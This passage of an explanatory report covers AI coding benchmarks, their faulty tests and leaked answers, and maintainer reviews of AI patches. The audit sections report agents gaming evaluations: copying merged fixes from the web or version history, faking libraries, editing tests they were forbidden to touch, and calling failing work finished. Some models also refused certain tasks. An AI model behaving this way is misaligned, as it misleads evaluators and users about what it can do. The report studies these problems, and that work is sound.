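^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

In Python, `\Z` matches only at the very end of a string. The gold patch makes this change on two lines because Django has one check for plain English letters and another for all alphabets.

A fail-to-pass test for this bug submits a name that ends in a line break and checks that Django rejects it. The test fails on the old code, which accepts the name. Pass-to-pass tests submit ordinary names, so a model can't pass by rejecting every name. A model could pass without using `\Z`, for example by keeping the `$` and adding a line that rejects any name containing a line break.

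The issue recommends `\Z`, so the model mostly has to find the right file and edit both lines. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, don't consider such hints a flaw, because people who report bugs to open-source projects often suggest a fix, and some projects ask them to. That is a fair defence of the benchmark's realism, but the hints also make some tasks easier than the word "bug" suggests.

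### SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers judging each task independently. The 500 tasks OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models.

The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an engineer who knew the project. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers rated 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour. The gold patches change an average of 5 lines in the first group and 14 in the second. The reviewers rated only three tasks at more than four hours. The estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks,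 which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. However, four tasks are too few to settle this, and the engineers may not have known the projects.

The selection process favours small tasks. Each pull request had to include tests, which is most common for fixes to isolated bugs, and reviewers then removed anything unclear. As a result, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests. Nearly half come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

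Verified also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can therefore still pass, and Brand and Denain cite a study that found some such patches.

A high score on Verified is good evidence that an agent can find and repair small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. The best score reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same, because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had already seen the answers.

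### New tasks for old projects

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built it to a similar design, but with harder tasks and more languages. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Scale AI keeps other tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

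The public tasks still come from past changes to real projects, and the answers are in the projects' later versions, where Poolside's agent found them. One remedy is to keep replacing the tasks with newer ones. The SWE-rebench leaderboard does this by scoring models on recently merged pull requests.

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, uses new tasks instead of past changes. Epoch AI describes the 113 tasks as written from scratch for 91 active open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve never submits the solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find them in the version history, and the agents have no internet access. The projects are public, however, so a model may still have been trained on their code.

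DeepSWE also differs from SWE-bench in its tests. SWE-bench uses tests that maintainers wrote with their own fix in mind, and these may call a function by a name that the issue never mentions. Each DeepSWE task has a specially written program that checks what the finished software does, however the agent built it. This is fairer to unusual solutions if the program's writer anticipated them. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* points out that DeepSWE's prompts are brief, whereas those in SWE-bench Pro are detailed. DeepSWE therefore rewards an agent that can complete a long task from a short request. The same article reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

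Each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but the score excludes attempts that hit a fault on the provider's side. In June 2026 Datacurve began copying the agent's finished change into a clean environment and running the checks there (LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*), so an agent can no longer affect its grade by altering the machine it worked on.

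The highest score that LLM Reference lists for this version is 79.0%, from Meta's own test of its Muse Wonder model in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% in Cognition's September comparison, and Kadam reported 75% for Claude Opus 5.5. Each of the 113 tasks is worth almost one percentage point, so Meta's score is about five tasks higher than the other two.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page tests whether a single score is a reasonable summary of a model's performance. The lab fitted a formula in which the chance of passing depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, with a correction for the test conditions. It fitted the formula to four-fifths of the results and used it to predict the rest. When the lab compared a pass with a failure from the held-back results, the formula had given the pass the higher probability about 85% of the time. A single ability score per model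 therefore predicts results fairly well, although models still differ in which tasks are hard for them.

### Grading the state of a machine

Programmers also spend time installing software, repairing broken systems and processing data, and little of this work ends in a pull request. Terminal-Bench tests agents on such work by giving them a command line and checking the machine's state when they stop. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

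The first release of Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks, which included configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security holes. In one task labelled easy, the agent has to learn from the manual how to use an encryption program it has never seen. For a task about setting up a web server, the tests might request a page and compare the reply with the expected text, regardless of which server program the agent had chosen. Agents get credit for any method that produces the right result, but none for tidy work that others could easily maintain.

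The Terminal-Bench team has revised the tasks several times. For version 2.1, published in May 2026, it changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that in eight of these, the limits on time, memory or processing power were so tight that even the reference solution couldn't always finish. In another, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected one in Spark SQL. Some tasks that no model had solved became solvable after the changes, so faults in the benchmark had caused some of the models' failures.

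Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July with 74 new tasks. A month later, the team removed eight of them for version 4.0 and repaired 19 others. It removed two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to do them, two because of quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were saturated, which the team defines as every current model in every family solving the task five times out of five.

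Cognition's comparison shows how much the newer tasks changed the picture. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 |

The same GPT-6 Astra model scored 90% on version 2.1 and 58% on version 4. On version 2.1, all six models are within 4.5 points of each other, and SWE-2 ranks first. On version 4, Astra scores more than twice as high as SWE-2. Scores probably fell mainly because the new tasks are harder. Developers had also had more time to train on tasks like the old ones, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Astra's lower score therefore doesn't mean that it got worse, and a leaderboard that mixes versions is misleading. The best published scores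 have since risen, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 65.8% on version 4.1, which also has 66 tasks.

### Harness, effort and cost

Each figure above is for a model running in a particular harness. Brand and Denain collected examples from SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in one harness and 70.2% in a custom one, and GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% with a similar change. The largest gap was for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% in Brand and Denain's tests and 57.6% in DeepSeek's reported tests. Some models often failed to call the harness's tools, and each such failure ended the attempt. Some harnesses also have the model write several solutions and submit the one that looks best, which raises both the score and the cost.

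Harnesses may matter less than they did. The Belgian research institute imec ran two models in three harnesses and found that the models solved between 44% and 53% of the tasks in every harness. That range amounts to only two or three tasks, which implies a test set of a few dozen at most, too small to rule out a difference of several points between harnesses. The safest reading is that a poor match between model and harness can greatly lower a score, while several good harnesses may give similar scores.

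Some testers run every model in the same harness. CAIS uses a bare one, Terminus-2, for SWE-bench Pro, and all current entries on the DeepSWE leaderboard use another, mini-SWE-agent. A shared harness isolates the model's contribution, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use other tools. Other testers run each model in its developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. That is closer to what a customer gets, but a high score may be partly due to the product.

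Evaluators also choose an effort setting, which controls how long a model works before it settles on an answer. Cognition reports that SWE-2 averaged 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum on FrontierCode 1.1 Main. Epoch AI lists each effort level of a model separately for this reason. A comparison between one model at maximum effort and another at medium partly reflects the difference in effort settings.

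The cost of running a benchmark can vary widely between models. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page lists this cost for each model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At maximum effort, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 16.4% for about $100, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% for about $9,600. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so Luna did at least as well for about a hundredth of the cost.

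The harness affects cost as well as accuracy. Providers charge less for text that their systems have recently processed and stored in a cache. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* found that open models cost far more to run in Claude Code through the reseller OpenRouter than in Terminus-2, because this combination made poor use of the cache.

Artificial Analysis reports cost and time next to each score. It calculates cost from the price of tokens bought directly from the provider, including any caching discount. Many programmers pay a fixed subscription instead, so their costs will differ. The reported time includes only the agent's work, not machine setup or grading. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions published figures that it attributed to Artificial Analysis but had not confirmed. In those figures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66, GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 62, though their costs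 differed by a factor of 60.

Those index figures also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than Opus 4.7, scored 58 in November, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the meantime. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.5 of the index was the average of DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a set of technical questions. Version 2.1 replaced DeepSWE with 132 tasks from FrontierCode 2.0, moved to Terminal-Bench 4.1, and kept 124 technical questions. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

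### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on the private code of working businesses, including a financial service and a popular events app. The company licensed the code and took its tasks from problems that the businesses' engineers deal with. All the earlier benchmarks use either public projects or tasks that testers made up.

In one task, a service has been sending invoices without tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some look up the rate for each buyer through an outside provider, and others charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. The agent has to work out from the code which rule applies to whom, call the correct version of the provider's service, add the tax to the invoice, and report the sale to the provider once the customer has paid. If the provider rejects an address,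 the agent's code must report the error and still issue the invoice. The instructions are one paragraph long, and Specific Labs requires that an agent can find anything else it needs in the code or the connected tools.

On Real-SWE in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol was last of eight with 16.2%, although it had beaten Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE by 72.7% to 67.4%. Specific Labs used each developer's own harness where there was one, which might explain some of the reversal. A more serious problem is that Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 attempts against Astra's 27. Repeated attempts show how reliable a model is on those tasks, but not how it would do on tasks that Specific Labs didn't choose. The low scores are good evidence that private business code can be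 difficult for current agents, but the ranking is much less certain.

### Requirements scattered among colleagues

At work, a programmer often has to find out what a request involves by asking around. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this with 101 assignments in 101 real projects, covering 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with their own knowledge and responsibilities. It starts with a short handover note and has to gather the rest of the requirements from colleagues and old records, some of which contradict each other. Hidden tests then check the code.

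These are large jobs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the note averages a little over 200 words, the missing requirements are spread over about six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, compared with two changed lines in the Django task.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
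|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the information they had.

To see how much of the trouble came from having to ask, the researchers gave Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 points for both, but neither completed more assignments. Cornelißen concludes that asking questions can't be the only difficulty, which is true, but the result is weaker than it looks. Suppose an assignment has 20 tests, and the agent has the same independent chance of passing each one. If that chance is 63%, the agent passes all 20 about once in 10,000 tries. If it is 79%, the figure is about once in 110.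 A large improvement in the agent's work could therefore add less than one completed assignment out of 101. (The real tests aren't independent, and failures must be concentrated in the harder assignments, or Astra wouldn't have completed eight.)

Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it did not follow up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% concerned one that Opus knew about but had not implemented correctly. Of the 826 requirements that Opus reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. In 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code.

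The language model GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more forthcoming or take longer to reply. Another model classified Opus's behaviour. The researchers analysed only Opus in this detail, so other agents may fail in other ways.

Models can score higher than this in a simulated workplace. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on office work with simulated colleagues. It counted a nine-hour workday as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than Astra and Opus 5.5, solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays, but 13 of the other models solved fewer than 20%. The higher top score could be due to the newer model, the different work, or both, since an ORGWorld agent doesn't have to write thousands of lines of code that pass every test.

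## Audits of the benchmarks: faulty tests and leaked answers

The scores so far depend on the hidden tests accepting correct code and rejecting wrong code, and on the model working out its answer instead of remembering it or looking it up. In 2026 OpenAI, Scale AI and others checked both assumptions for the SWE-bench family and found serious problems with each.

### The tasks that models kept failing

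In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It picked the tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

That figure applies only to the audited tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Their tests can't be rejecting every correct answer, but they may still accept wrong ones. Choosing tasks by how often a model fails them finds tests that are too strict but misses tests that are too lenient.

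In June 2025, Brand and Denain had put the error rate much lower, at 5% to 10%. They took 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. Forty tasks is a small sample, but sampling error could explain a true rate of only up to about 50%, still below OpenAI's 59.4%. Brand and Denain also tried to be strict. The two groups of tasks differ, but the gap most likely arose because six engineers and a second team found faults that a quicker check missed.

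### Too narrow and too wide

In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the issue in pylint-4551 asks that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs also show type hints, which are notes declaring that a value is, say, a string. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model that gives its function a different name, or changes an existing function instead, fails with an import error before any test runs.

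Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description hadn't asked for. For instance, sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in a function for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). One use of the function is to find every *x* for which *x*⁵ and 289 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. It missed *x* = 0, which is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17 and both remainders are zero. The task description mentions only this problem, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only this one fails.

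If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to improve. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't require. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Narrow tests therefore lower scores and also give an advantage to models that remember later changes to the project.

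### Getting models to recite the answer

OpenAI tested how much models had memorized by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details. It could change the instructions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its questions to the replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions.

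All three models reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. When given only the number of the Django task about usernames with an invisible line break, Gemini returned the issue and the change from `$` to `\Z` on both lines. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and the code below it that the patch had removed.

OpenAI overstates how closely GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from memory. The task was to stop Django from searching its user database when someone tries to log in without a username. OpenAI writes that the model produced the exact gold patch, and the wording of the new condition matches. But the maintainers placed the condition after a step that looks for the username under another label, such as `email`, and the model placed it before that step. On a site where people log in by email, the model's version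 could block every login. The model had labelled its answer as approximate.

These transcripts show that the models' training data contained some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely, or how many tasks were strongly contaminated. A model that can recite the change from `$` to `\Z` could probably have worked it out without having seen the task, since the issue recommends it.

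Concern about leaked answers predates coding agents. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of the short-program benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Models in that study did 32% to 62.5% better on problems that closely resembled pre-training data than on problems that resembled it least. Exercises with many near-copies online are probably also the most common and the easiest, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

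### SWE-bench Pro and the score that was too high

The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, and no model could reproduce a complete patch from memory. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents built on Codex then examined each flagged task, running its tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and counted 249 broken ones (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

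Many of the faults were like those in Verified, and some descriptions contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

Not all of these faults make a task harder. Some tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. Without those tasks, the figures imply a limit on what a model could achieve without seeing the answers:

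| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Of these, tests check too little | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Tasks that should be unsolvable | 170 (23.3%) | 180 (24.6%) |
| Highest possible score | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Yet the best score that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. That is 26 more than the number of fair tasks by the first count, and 36 more by the second. OpenAI doesn't discuss the mismatch.

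Leaked answers could explain it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on Pro. The model scored 87.1% in the usual environment and 73.0%, below both limits, when Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access.

A model could also pass by luck, since a task that OpenAI calls broken isn't always impossible. Maintainers tend to follow the habits of their own project, and a model that reads the surrounding code may guess the name or format that a hidden test expects. Scale AI later repaired Pro, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, looked at 27 tasks with corrected instructions. On the old versions, every agent set-up they tried had failed the same 18 tasks, but each of the other nine had been passed by at least one set-up despite the fault.

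OpenAI's reviewers may also have called too many tasks broken. Scale AI's own audits flagged 200 tasks too, and its engineers left 43 unchanged. If OpenAI was wrong equally often, the limit would rise to about 82%, just above the best score. But more than half of the flags Scale AI's engineers rejected were claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Such mistakes wouldn't affect the count of unsolvable tasks, so reviewer error probably explains less than the calculation suggests. Leakage is the best-supported explanation, because both Cursor and Scale AI measured it directly.

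### How often agents look up the answer

NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. In May 2026 Datacurve audited Pro and found the same leaked version histories that Poolside had found, according to VentureBeat.

Cursor's finding that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes comes from the same tests. An auditing model read all 731 runs without being told which had passed. Opus found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web in 57% of the runs, and found the fix in the project's history in 9%.

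The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points, or 63% of the score, but closing the leaks lowered it by only 14 points. Opus could evidently have solved most of these tasks without looking up the fixes. Some of the 14-point drop may have nothing to do with leaked answers, because the restrictions also blocked documentation that a programmer would normally read. Jain reports a larger drop for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which the company would have no reason to exaggerate. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point.

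Leaks of this size can change a ranking. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June because of copied fixes. According to The Decoder, Codex running GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so leakage may not be the only reason for the change.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine languages. They counted copying from the web, local history or memory as a shortcut. With the usual prompt and an internet connection, the models attempted a shortcut in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs. The researchers then tried cutting the connection and, separately, instructing the models to work independently and listing the forbidden sources. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single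 attempt.

| Model | Usual prompt, internet on | Usual prompt, internet off | Told to work independently, internet on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

Each model scored nearly the same with either change, so the extra 7 to 13 points probably came mostly from shortcuts. The instruction also reduced shortcut attempts to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs, while cutting the connection barely changed their frequency.

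The three models being tested also decided, by majority vote, what counted as a shortcut, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers compared the verdicts with human judgements on Qwen's runs, and the two agreed on 87.8% of the attempts.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects. The environment had no network connection and no trace of later versions, so there was no fix to find. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui believes they learned to do this during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked answers. That explanation fits what happened at Poolside, but Gui didn't train any models to test it.

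Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in that study. Gui regards its only suspicious step as normal work on the task, and concludes that recent Claude models have stopped cheating in this way. Cursor's results for the same model are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Gui's agents could read code and propose a plan but not edit anything. Jain noticed that attempts became more frequent when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping. A rate of gaming measured in one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

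The problem extends beyond SWE-bench. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its software tasks in the same harness. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

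Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except for GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study found the same pattern, except for Claude models, while the SpecBench study found less cheating in more capable models.

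### What repairing a benchmark takes

Scale AI published its repaired version of Pro in October 2026, with 391 of the 731 tasks repaired and 89 removed, leaving 642. The repaired and removed tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading set-up or the container, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and exhausted the machine's memory.

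The most common fault in the instructions was leaving out a requirement that the tests checked. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name couldn't be read, agents followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but failed because the test required `Sample`. None of the earlier agent set-ups had solved this task, but after Scale AI corrected the instructions, all five that it tried did.

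Engineers corrected the instructions and never rewrote a test to match them. For each correction from the audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the reference solution then had to solve the task from the corrected instructions alone. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, about two hours per task.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The set is saturated for the strongest models, but Dan and colleagues argue that it is still useful for cheaper models and for comparing costs. They also picked out 51 hard tasks on which scores run from 52.9% to 98.0%. Memorization could still contribute to these scores, because the fixes were public before the models were trained.

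### Remedies and their costs

Closing off the agents' environment is the most direct way to stop them from finding answers during a run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running agents with no network access and deleting any project history from after the date of the issue. CAIS made similar changes for its tests on SWE-bench Pro and warns that stronger models may find other ways around them. Scale AI also had to move each finished change into a clean container before testing it, because some agents that couldn't download a library had made a fake one on their own machine.

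Stopping agents from looking things up makes a benchmark less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time. Adams and colleagues didn't want to stop their agent from reading the source code of libraries that a project used. In one run, the agent found a small program for a similar problem on the program author's website and drew ideas from it. They couldn't dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's job.

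Instructing a model not to copy takes much less work, but results vary. Poolside's instruction reduced gaming in a model prone to it but did not end it. In tests that METR published in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, a model asked not to cheat still did so 80% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues' instruction worked well, perhaps because it was more specific, although their models were also newer.

None of this prevents a model from remembering a fix it saw in training. To keep tasks out of training data, some benchmark builders make them private, as Scale AI does with part of Pro, but then outsiders can't check them for faults. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing what it contained, how it was vetted, or how other companies' models scored.

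Newly written tasks can be public and still have no answers online. On DeepSWE, the models Ludwig and colleagues tested tried shortcuts in more than half of their runs with the usual prompt, but a shortcut helped them pass in at most 7.7% of those runs. People have to write each task and its grader, which is one reason such benchmarks are small. Later models may also train on the tasks once they are published.

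LiveCodeBench and the SWE-rebench leaderboard date their tasks so that testers can use ones newer than a model's training data, but a project that adds tasks continually can't practically have six engineers review each one. A fix that a maintainer merged last week is also already on the web, so the tester still has to block web access from the test environment.

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the testers did about leaks. It would also give a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one. Ganhotra wants the same from companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 already have notes about possible memorisation beside their benchmark scores.

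OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check which of the supposedly unsolvable Pro tasks the best model had passed. An audit trail would let other people recalculate the scores, but producing one takes expert time, and publishing the tests' hidden requirements would help anyone who wanted to train a model to meet them.

Artificial Analysis now publishes part of such a record. It gives zero to attempts that pass by gaming the test and reports how often this happens for each agent. On FrontierCode, it uses a rule-based scanner and a judging model to find these attempts, so an agent still gets credit for any trick that neither detects.

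## Studies that ask maintainers whether they would accept the code

Even when the tests are fair, a maintainer may not want to merge a patch that passes them. The patch may duplicate a function that the project already has, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in another. Two groups tried to measure this in 2026. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Cognition had maintainers list what they would require of a change, then graded models against those requirements.

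### Patches that had passed the tests

METR published its study in March. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR took the patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good code.

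The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. Knowing could easily have affected their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of these requests without comment. Some gave a bad fix or a failed build as the reason, while others said only that the code looked AI-written.

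METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 32 of them (68%). Possible reasons for rejecting the others include differences in taste between maintainers, changes in the projects' standards, and the absence from METR's review of the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request.

METR adjusted the models' results by dividing them by the 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

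After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as roughly half.

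The maintainers chose between accepting a patch and requesting changes, and developers usually make the requested changes and resubmit. The evidence therefore doesn't support The Decoder's report that about half of these patches would never get merged.

The adjustment is also imprecise because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would give a model with 34% acceptance an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

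METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests, so maintainers' requests for small final touches can't explain the whole gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers sorted their reasons for rejecting patches into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, meaning they were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. Some broke other code, and others did not fix the reported problem. The tests had accepted wrong code in the last two cases.

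The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on quality, whereas 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was clearly worse on quality than the Claude models.

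It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Over METR's study period, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. This result is suggestive at best and is based on five models. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the trend went the other way.

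Some features of the study made the AI patches look worse than they should. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, while the human patches were final versions that had been through review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR helped the models by deleting their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would be a common reason to send back a real pull request.

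METR checked whether the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and thought the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. OpenAI found overly strict tests to be much more common, but it chose tasks that a model often failed. METR's 27 issues, from three projects, are too few to settle how common such tests are.

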